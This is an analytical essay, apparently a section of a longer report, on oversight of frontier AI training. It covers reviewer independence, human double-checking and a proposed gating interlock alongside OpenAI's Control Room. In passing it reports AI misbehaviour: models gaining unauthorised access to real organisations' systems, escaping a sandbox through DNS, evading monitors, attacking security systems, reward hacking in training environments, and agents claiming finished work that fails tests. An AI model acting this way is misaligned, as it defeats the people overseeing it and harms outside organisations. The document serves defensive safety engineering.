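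### Reviewers and their evidence

The people who want a model to advance usually also run the tests, write the reports and know where the problems are. Their reports can be skewed without any dishonesty, because a team that has spent months on a model will tend to interpret ambiguous results favorably. A review committee that meets for an afternoon has little chance of finding a result the team left out.

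David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough. Robinson's essay, which thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, focuses more on the companies' culture than on particular rules. This is one departing employee's view, but Robinson assembled the public evidence for launches and so is better placed than most to judge how seriously colleagues took it.

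Anthropic has tried to bring in readers who have less at stake. It says in its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview that its internal Stress-Testing Team, its technical employees and some outside reviewers can read passages removed from the public version. It asks the reviewers to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. For the August report, Anthropic also gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its conflict of interest as a Claude model. Such a review can quickly catch contradictions between a report and the company's files, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude models can be trusted, which was the report's main question.

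METR has done the most substantial outside reviews. For one review, on the risk that AI automates AI research, it drew on five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. These reviews can change what a company publishes. While METR (2026) was reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version, and METR expected the public text to change accordingly. The same happened with the review of automated research that METR (2026) published in May.

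METR's reviews come too late to act as stage reviews. METR published its review of the sabotage report in March 2026, when customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. Its review of the August report's section on misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) appeared on 20 October, after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

That October review is the most critical of them. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

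Anthropic had also rated the risk "low", but for different reasons. Its August report raised the rating from "very low" to reflect uncertainty, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If Anthropic is right, the rating should hold for somewhat more capable models. METR's argument depends on the models being too weak to do much damage, so if METR is right, the rating could stop holding after the next big advance in capability. A reviewer deciding on a new model would need to know which argument is right, and the rating alone doesn't show that.

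That autumn, Amodei published a long defence of Anthropic in reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin. He cited costly decisions such as the Mythos delay and counted the company's detailed reports in its favour. The point about the reports has some merit. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of them and came to value them because they disclose alarming mistakes that Anthropic could have kept quiet. But METR questioned whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and more disclosure only helps with that if somebody then collects better evidence.

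OpenAI's outside assessors began work in November 2026 under tighter conditions than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

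Apollo Research, one of the four, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, according to the terms thezvi quotes. This right is valuable because readers at least learn where the gap is. The assessors publish reports but have no vote on whether a model moves to the next stage.

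### Overruling the reviewers and rewriting the rules

The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. One argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive is that the chief executive answers to the board for it, whereas it can easily become unclear who in a committee is responsible. A veto would also give the group less power than it seems to while the chief executive appoints its members every year. Longer terms and appointment by the board would probably protect the group's independence better than a veto alone. OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning runs include several vetoes and so go further on this point than its deployment rules.

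Leaders can also change the standard a review applies, which is less conspicuous than overruling the review. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which did not yet exist. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached that level. The company was rewriting the framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

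OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had worked out what safeguards a Critical model required, built them and assessed them itself.

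The safeguards may still have been good. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59%. But the company found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to. An outsider can't tell how much each result counted, because nobody had published the standard before the results came in.

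Competition gives companies another reason to loosen their rules. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which thezvi reads as committing it to hold back a dangerous model only while the company leads. Anthropic argues that the world may end up less safe if careful developers pause and careless ones continue. That could be true, but every developer can claim that the others are the careless ones. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments on pausing, and Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

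Flexible rules make it harder to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets one at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after the estimate that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The phrase "dramatic acceleration" leaves even more room for argument than the estimate does, and under the policy Anthropic decides which argument is strong enough.

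Companies need to revise their policies, since some of the rules written in 2023 fit 2026 models badly. But they could record the hash of the policy version in force when a review begins, as the invented plan does for its dataset. A model under review would then have to meet that version. To apply a newer, weaker version, leadership would have to ask the board for an exception in writing, before anyone had seen the final test results.

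## Human checks on individual steps

A committee that approves a model for its next stage relies on many earlier steps that its members can't check themselves, such as testing the network, loading the right version of the dataset, and looking at what the grader receives. If someone made a mistake in one of these steps, the committee bases its decision on wrong information. Developers can have a person check each step before work continues, but how many mistakes this catches depends heavily on how they set up the check.

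### Four ways to check a step

Take step 2 of the invented plan, in which an engineer tests whether anything inside the sandbox can reach the internet.

In a self-check, the engineer reviews the work before moving on. This catches slips such as a mistyped address or a skipped line, but rarely a misunderstanding, because the engineer will still misunderstand during the review. NUREG/CR-1278, a draft handbook on human error in nuclear plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued in 1980, gives people little or no credit for checking their own work.

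A second person can watch while the engineer works, and may notice a command typed into the wrong machine and stop it before it does any harm, which no later check can do. But the watcher also learns what the engineer thinks is correct, and may accept it without checking. The NRC handbook describes an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in a separate set of instructions, then watch the meter while a worker tightened a part. Instead, the inspector asked the worker what the torque should be and stood behind the worker, who looked back at the inspector and not at the meter. After a while the inspector said it was fine. This check should catch about nine errors in ten when done properly, but here the inspector added no independent check.

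In an independent check, a second person establishes the facts without seeing the first person's answer. For example, a second engineer is told only to find out whether a sandbox can reach the outside. They choose which addresses to try, run a separate test and write down the result before the two engineers compare results. This can catch misunderstandings and faulty tools as well as slips, as long as the second engineer doesn't share the same misunderstanding or use the same faulty tool. It takes about as much effort as doing the work twice.

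A hold point is a place in the plan that work may not pass without a signature. It ensures that the check happens before the next step and that a particular person answers for it, but it doesn't make anyone better at finding errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes advisory reviews, where a job can still run after a reviewer rejects it, from gates, which stop the job. A signature box in a document is advisory. A developer could turn it into a gate by giving the signer the only credential that can start the job.

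A signature is weak evidence that a step was done properly. The NRC handbook gives initials no more credit than a tick, because people soon write initials just as mechanically. Using a checklist properly means doing one step, ticking it, and then going on to the next. The handbook estimates that people fail to do this about half the time, and some of its reviewers thought this was optimistic. Its staff had watched workers carry out several steps and then tick them all at once. A form that requires a measured value, such as the number of connections the engineer tried and how many failed, is harder to fill in from habit.

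The handbook says the checker should inspect the valve itself, because log entries and tags only show what somebody believed. It adds that up to three-quarters of undetected valve and switch errors arose when staff returned equipment to its normal state after other work. A similar error in an AI run would be an engineer opening a sandbox to install software and forgetting to close it afterwards.

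### When two people miss the same error

Suppose an engineer makes a mistake in 1 step out of 100, and a checker misses 1 mistake in 20. If the two errors are independent, the chance that a step contains an uncaught mistake is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Double-checking looks attractive because of this 20-fold reduction.

A checker is usually less likely to catch the mistakes an engineer actually makes than other mistakes. A misleading label or ambiguous instruction that fooled the engineer is likely to fool the checker too, and a checker who trusts the engineer doesn't expect to find any mistakes.

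The handbook deals with this by defining five levels of dependence. Let N be the checker's basic miss rate, meaning the chance of missing a mistake when the first person has no influence on the checker. What matters in practice is the conditional miss rate, the chance that the checker misses a mistake given that the first person has just made it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the equations from the final 1983 edition and show that all five are versions of one formula:

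conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which can be read as the fraction of cases in which the checker repeats the first person's mistake. In the rest, the checker works independently. The table applies the formula to the example above, with N = 0.05 and a first person who errs once in 100 steps.

| Dependence | a | Conditional miss rate | With N = 0.05 | Undetected errors per step |
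|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0975 | 0.00098 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.186 | 0.00186 |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N)/2 | 0.525 | 0.00525 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

At high dependence, the check roughly halves the number of errors. Simple multiplication, which assumes zero dependence, predicts that the check would divide the number by 20.

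Better checkers hardly help when dependence is high. If training checkers cuts their basic miss rate from 0.05 to 0.01, the rate of undetected errors falls by a factor of five at zero dependence, but only by about 4%, from 0.00525 to 0.00505, at high dependence.

More checkers don't help much either. The NRC handbook treats successive checkers as highly dependent on each other and gives no credit for more than two on a routine task. In the example, a second checker would cut undetected errors from 0.00525 to about 0.0028, still more than five times the rate with one independent checker. The handbook cites an experiment in which experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two. They found essentially nothing new after the sixth, even though they knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge.

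A common worry is that people get careless when they know somebody will check their work. The handbook calls this a misconception because, for the check to do net harm, carelessness would have to add more errors than the check removes. This is convincing for an independent check, where the first person would have to become 20 times as error-prone. At high dependence, they would only have to become about twice as error-prone, which seems quite possible.

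### How good are these numbers?

The miss rate of 0.05 is roughly the handbook's estimate for a one-off check done with full attention. For routine checks, the estimate is 0.10 with a checklist and 0.20 without written material. If the checker takes a separate measurement, the estimate drops to 0.01. The NRC had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so it extrapolated from industrial studies, in which inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects, and from experience in weapons production.

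The degrees of dependence have even less evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. According to the 1980 draft, low dependence was first placed a quarter of the way from zero to complete dependence. That scale was dropped because its results were too far from those for independent tasks, and the final values were chosen because they gave believable answers. On the discarded scale, low dependence would let through about 0.0029 errors per step in the example, three times the figure in the table.

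Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data, using errors that student operators made on a reactor simulator. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of a are between 20% and 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence. The estimates are shaky because each rests on only one or two occasions when both actions failed, in 12 to 16 trials. Every pair listed had at least one such occasion, which pushes the estimates up. Both actions were also by the same person in each trial, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about a checker.

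For any plausible values, the table shows that independence does more to catch errors than extra care or extra people. It shouldn't be used to predict how many errors a particular check will let through.

### Making a checker more independent

A later NRC method uses the same formulas and sets the level of dependence according to whether the same crew takes both actions, whether the second action follows soon after the first, whether it is in the same place, and whether there are any new cues. If the same crew acts soon afterwards in the same place, the second action counts as completely dependent on the first, even if there are new cues. Dependence counts as low if a different crew acts later.

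Applied to an AI run, two engineers from one team who check a setting at the same desk within minutes count as one person. If someone from another team checks it the next morning, the example's undetected errors drop from 0.01 to about 0.001, without anyone working harder. (The price is a night's delay, and the setting may change in the meantime.)

How a step is checked matters as well as who checks it. The 1980 NRC handbook illustrates this with a tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures from top to bottom twice is likely to repeat a slip, but adding from bottom to top the second time makes the second result much less dependent on the first. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent. But if the instructions on the form are ambiguous, the taxpayer will probably misread them the same way the next day. An accountant who works from the client's false but believable records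 has no chance of finding the error.

An engineer who checks a sandbox by rerunning a colleague's test script will repeat any mistakes in the script. Writing a new script is better, but if both engineers work from a list of escape routes that leaves out DNS, both will report that the sandbox is sealed even if DNS is open. A model at OpenAI used DNS to get out of its sandbox in September 2026.

A check that looks thorough can still miss a mistake if it relies on the same wrong source as the work being checked. In a 1991 hospital accident that the NRC uses in its training material, a physicist picked up a chart next to the console of a radiation machine and programmed the treatment from it. The chart belonged to another patient. The physicist and a physician then verified that the machine's printout matched the chart, which it did because the treatment had been programmed from that chart. As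 the treatment began, an observer happened to ask how long it would take. The physician said about a minute and a half, and the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The physician went back to the chart and found the mistake. The patient's lips had received an unintended dose, with no reported ill effects by the time investigators visited.

The observer's question worked because it made two people state separately what they expected. A developer can do the same before a run by separately asking the engineer and the research lead which dataset the run will use, how long it will last and what the model will be able to access. If their answers differ, at least one of them has misunderstood the plan.

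### Double-checking medicines

The best field evidence on second checkers comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose, and a reviewer who didn't know which method they had used then compared what the patient received with the medical record.

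Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than 90% of these, but only 36 of the checks, 1% of the required total, were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

Primed checks made no clear difference. The odds of an error with a required double check were 0.89 times the odds without a complete one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is consistent with anything from a moderate benefit to a slight harm. When nurses chose to do a double check that wasn't required, the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high (0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps people check better when they have a reason to, but nurses who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

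The study's 36 cases are too few to show whether independent checks work, but they are good evidence that a rule requiring independent checks usually doesn't produce them.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies had not defined independent checking or measured whether it took place, a limitation that *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* also stresses.

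An older comparison did find a benefit. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites it as finding 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a difference that the original researchers doubted was clinically relevant. It is a reduction of 29%. Putting that into the dependence formula with N = 0.05 gives a degree of dependence of about 0.7, worse than the nuclear handbook's "high". (This is a rough calculation, since it treats every recorded error as one that the second nurse could have caught.)

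Human checks are weak partly because people skip parts of them. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check procedure. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% did any of the other items. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, lists interruptions, high workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and the feeling that the check isn't necessary. Hospitals have partly switched to barcode scanners and software that blocks some orders, but these also fail in some cases.

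An engineer who messages a colleague "network's sealed, can you sign?" is asking for a primed check, because the message gives the colleague the expected answer before they look. The comparison with medicine is close here because the weakness comes mostly from how people treat a trusted colleague's answer, not from the drug.

### Surgical checklists

Checklists are another way to organise checks, and two large studies of them came to different conclusions. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through at three pauses that are essentially hold points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

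*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other improvements over the same period could account for some of the decline.

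*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths includes reductions in the odds of up to a fifth, far short of the near-halving in the earlier study.

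Both results may be right. The eight hospitals in the first study volunteered, trained their teams and had researchers on site, and several of them had much higher complication rates to start with. In Ontario, hospitals adopted checklists on a large scale under government pressure and reported almost perfect compliance. Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, argued in an editorial on the Ontario study that the result was probably due to teams not really using the checklist. That would fit the medication studies, but the same explanation could be used to defend any checklist after a disappointing result.

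The Ontario study is more relevant to an AI developer. A company that adds a checklist to its launch procedure and counts completed forms will resemble the Ontario hospitals much more than the eight hospitals where staff were enthusiastic and researchers were watching.

### The evaluations that were not offline

In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had been running with a live internet connection for months, although the model had been told it had no internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company knew it was open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). As a result, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of several organisations.

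The false belief lasted from January, the date of the earliest known incident, until 23 July. Anthropic started looking through its records that day because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Until then, no check inside either company had revealed the open connection. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either.

Neither company's belief that the environment was offline was a check on the other's, because neither belief came from a measurement, even though involving two companies made it look as if there was a second checker. In the handbook's terms, this is complete dependence.

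Even a rough version of the network test in the invented plan would probably have exposed the open connection within minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every route to the internet before the evaluations, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires a person or a system to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and has asked outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the same rule.

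Test instructions used to tell the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic now also wants them to tell the model not to access the internet. Nobody had checked the old statement, and it was false whenever the configuration was wrong. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

Anthropic's search for incidents had a weakness similar to that of the evaluations. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic discovered only in August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR. Those runs contained a fourth incident, the one from January. Collecting the records acted like an unplanned independent check, because staff went through the runs again for a different purpose and in a different way.

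This is a company's account of its own failure, and METR's investigation may add to it, but the central point doesn't depend on fine details. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and everyone involved thought they were isolated.

### Too much to review

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years to read them. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

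AI developers produce work faster than they can review it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating reinforcement learning environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their graders) faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person had to decide on each flag. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month to rebuild the process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use because of problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

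In some cases the human reviewers dismissed a correct flag as a false positive, and a flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many such cases there were or blame workload for them. But a reviewer with a long queue has an incentive to decide that the monitor is wrong, because dismissing a flag takes less work than acting on it.

People dismiss alarms even when lives are at stake. According to the NRC training material, three technologists and a physician noticed a radiation alarm during a cancer treatment in 1992 and concluded that it was broken. They reset it and sent the patient back to a nursing home. Nobody used the available portable meter. The radioactive source stayed inside the patient for almost four days, and the NRC's medical consultant judged that it probably contributed to the patient's death. Run plans should therefore require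 at least as much evidence to dismiss an alarm as to confirm it. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

AI-written code adds to reviewers' workload. Jarmak notes that reviewers were already scarce in large organisations before AI coding agents began proposing changes. An agent's report that it has finished doesn't reduce the work much. In 1,750 attempts at 50 tasks by four models, one model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed an external test. If an agent reports that it has tested the network, the plan should count this as a self-check.

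Asking for more approvals can make human checks less effective. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start to click "approve" by reflex. They suggest that software sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them, then refuse the clearly dangerous ones, allow the clearly harmless ones and send only the rest to a person. They report no measurements of how well this works, and the software can put an action in the wrong group.

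Whether to check every step quickly or a few carefully depends on how well the reviewer can predict which steps contain errors. Suppose a hypothetical team starts 60 steps a day, and its reviewer has time for either 18 careful checks that miss 5% of errors or 60 quick ones that miss half. If errors are spread evenly over the steps, the careful checks cover only 30% of them, so quick checks catch more. If the 18 steps the reviewer picks contain more than about 53% of the errors, careful checks catch more. A team can estimate its own numbers from past deviations.

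Some companies and governments respond to doubts about an automated system by requiring a human to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. The requirement can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. The policies concern government decisions about citizens, which are very different from a network test, but the demand for evidence applies well to both.

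A developer can get that evidence by occasionally leaving a connection open on purpose in a harmless sandbox and recording whether the checker finds it. One miss in 20 trials would suggest a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%, so more trials are needed. To measure how much a second check depends on the first, the developer can tell half of the checkers that a colleague has already found the sandbox sealed. If they miss many more open connections than the other half, the second checks at the company are mostly influenced by the first checker's result.

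## Building an automated interlock

An engineer in a hurry can skip a check, and a colleague who has just heard that the sandbox is sealed will probably agree that it is. An interlock prevents both mistakes for the conditions it covers, because the run can't start until a program has found the evidence that the plan requires.

Such a program, or gate, has to control something the run needs, such as the chips, the dataset or the model's output. The team can ignore the gate's refusals if it can get the same thing another way.

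### The algorithm

The gate below enforces a run plan written as a state machine, such as the invented plan for training a model to fix software bugs. REGISTER runs once for each job, ADVANCE runs when someone tries to move the job to its next state, and RENEW runs every few seconds while the job is working.

```
REGISTER(plan hash, code hash)
    find the plan with this hash
    if no such plan exists, or any approver's signature is missing: REFUSE
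    store a new job ID with both hashes and the state "Approved"
    return the job ID

ADVANCE(job ID, next state)
    lock the job's record until this procedure ends
    if the plan has no transition from the current state to the next: REFUSE
    for each precondition of that transition:
        fetch the signed evidence
        if it is missing, too old, from the wrong signer,
           about a different object, or shows a failure: REFUSE
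    write the decision and the hashes of the evidence to the log
    set the job's state to the next state

RENEW(job ID)
    if someone has stopped the job, or it has exceeded a limit: REFUSE
    log and return a signed permission that expires in 30 seconds

REFUSE = log the reason and grant nothing
Any error or timeout counts as REFUSE
```

REGISTER ties the job to one version of one plan through the plan's hash, which changes with any edit. A name alone would still match if somebody edited the plan after its approval. The code hash likewise ties the job to one version of the training program. If the team later changes the code, it has to submit the new hash before the run can go from "Paused" back to "Training".

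Approvals are signatures on the plan's hash. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would be among those who review a run's safety case, according to IT之家, and each could veto the run. A gate can implement vetoes very simply by requiring every signature, so that anyone who withholds one stops the run. (An approver on holiday stops it too, so the plan should name deputies.)

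The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* call for structured safety documentation before "continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. Read literally, that includes runs already under way. A gate could enforce this by requiring the signatures again whenever a paused run resumes.

### Signed evidence

A gate can't directly observe whether a sandbox is sealed, so it relies on a report and needs a way to detect forged or outdated ones. Digital signatures protect against forgery but don't by themselves show that a report is current. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from the report. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the report and that nobody has changed it since.

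A separate testing service should hold the secret key that signs network test reports. If the training team holds it, the team can sign a report of a test that never took place. The report should contain the hash of the sandbox settings, the time, the result of each connection attempt, and a random number that the gate issued for this job. Without the random number, a team could reuse an earlier passing report from another sandbox with the same settings.

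The plan also has to specify where the test starts. OpenAI describes several layers of isolation in its research systems: sandboxes that restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines that separate the job from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If the sandbox leaks but the network barrier holds, a test that tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox will still pass, and nobody will notice that the run has lost a layer of protection. A separate report for each layer would reveal the leak.

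A signed report can still be wrong. A testing service that doesn't test DNS access will sign a passing report for a sandbox with unrestricted DNS access.

### Deciding, permitting and logging

ADVANCE treats missing evidence as a failure. It is easy to write a program that approves a step if no report on file shows a failure, but that program would also approve a job with no reports at all.

The lock prevents the gate from approving the same request twice. If an engineer accidentally submits a request to start training twice within a second, a gate without a lock could read the state "Grader tested" both times, approve both requests and start two copies of the run, each with a budget of 100,000 chip-hours. With the lock, the second request has to wait until the first has been handled. By then the state is "Training", and the gate rejects the second request because the plan has no transition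 from "Training" to itself.

The recorded state changes when the gate grants a request, so it shows only that the gate allowed the step to begin. The gate checks that the step succeeded through the preconditions of the next step, which serve the same purpose as the return signal from the railway track. In the invented plan, the grader test can't start until a log shows that every outbound connection failed in the network test.

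If permissions expire after 30 seconds, the gate can stop a run by no longer renewing them. If they lasted for the whole run, stopping it would mean finding every machine that holds a copy of the permission and revoking it there. Each permission should name the job, the step and the remaining budget, and should work only on the machines assigned to that job, so that another job can't use a copy of it.

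The gate logs each decision before it grants a request. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a run under way with no record of who or what had allowed it. The gate also logs refusals, because the safety lead would want to know about ten refused attempts to start training in one evening. The log needs protection from later edits. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines suggest write-once storage for the transcripts of AI agents, and the gate's log could be kept there too.

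### Control Room

The best-documented gate at an AI developer is OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt their model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause them. It covers "every research inference workload", where inference means running a model to get output from it.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the sequence. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case and receives an ID. When the job needs model output, it sends a request with this ID to an inference engine. The engine runs the model only after checking with Control Room that the job is still authorized. If a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room denies authorization and the engine refuses the request.

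Every job needs an ID, but only jobs with agentic inference, where a model acts as an agent, need a safety case. CIOL points out that one ID covers all the models and engines a job uses. This matters in reinforcement learning, where one model may attempt the tasks while another grades them, because a single instruction cuts off both.

Control Room fails closed. If an engine can't get an answer because of a technical fault or an attack on the service, it refuses the request. A model that knocked out Control Room would therefore cut off its own output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this mode was already working for research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to other research within days.

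### Why the check sits in the inference layer

Raj reports that teams at OpenAI write their own job code and change it often. If OpenAI had given researchers a few lines of code that check for a stop instruction and asked every team to include them, some teams would have forgotten the lines, copied an old version, or had a bug that kept the program from reaching them. An engineer trying to stop a misbehaving job would have had to rely on the same code that might be at fault.

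All these jobs get their model output from the inference engines, which have only a few centralised and fairly uniform code paths. OpenAI can put the check there once and maintain it, and it will still apply however researchers change their own code.

The drawback is that an engine has little information about the plan. A request contains a job ID and some text for the model to process. It doesn't have to show whether the run is in its first phase or its third, or whether anyone has tested the sandbox. The researchers' code contains that information, but OpenAI doesn't want to depend on that code. A gate in the inference layer can therefore enforce the order of steps only if some other record, outside the researchers' control, tracks the run's progress.

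Control Room is for research only. The systems that serve customers are more centralised, and OpenAI could already take a model offline there.

### Where the 35 seconds come from

Checking every request with the central service creates a lot of traffic. Suppose a company has 5,000 engines, and each handles 100 requests a second for one job. (These numbers are invented.) The service would have to answer 500,000 checks a second, and every request would have to wait for its answer.

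The usual solution is a cache, which stores a recent answer and reuses it. If each engine reuses an answer for 30 seconds, 5,000 engines send only about 167 checks a second, 3,000 times fewer than without a cache. But an engine that received a "yes" just before somebody stopped the job will keep serving the job until that answer expires. Caching answers for twice as long halves the number of checks but doubles the longest delay before the engine stops.

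OpenAI attributes the 35 seconds to a caching layer of this kind and says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. One way it could get close is to send each stop instruction straight to the engines so that they delete the cached answer at once. The expiry time should stay as a backup, since an engine that misses the instruction would otherwise continue indefinitely.

A 35-second delay matters more for some jobs than for others. At 100 tokens (word fragments) per second, one agent can write 3,500 tokens in that time, enough for a fair number of commands. A job with 1,000 agents can write 3.5 million. Still, the delay is much shorter than the two and a half hours that a run continued after an alert in September 2026. The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system has decided to stop the job.

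### What Control Room does not check

Control Room corresponds to REGISTER and RENEW in the algorithm, but the published sequence has no equivalent of ADVANCE. A job can therefore have a valid ID and an approved safety case even if a step in its plan never took place.

OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers attack the sandbox using checkpoints from frontier training runs, "subject to a safety analysis". The team therefore has to save a checkpoint first, then analyse whether it is safe to use as an attacker, then let it attack the sandbox and fix what it finds, presumably before training goes much further. If the team runs the attack before the analysis, it has told a possibly dangerous model to break out. An authorization check would allow this as long as the attack job had permission to run.

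OpenAI could enforce the order of activities using its existing system. Control Room already keeps a record for each job, which the engines consult. OpenAI could add the run's current state to that record and have the service deny output for any activity the state doesn't allow, without changing the engines. Most of the work would be writing sufficiently precise plans and producing the signed evidence.

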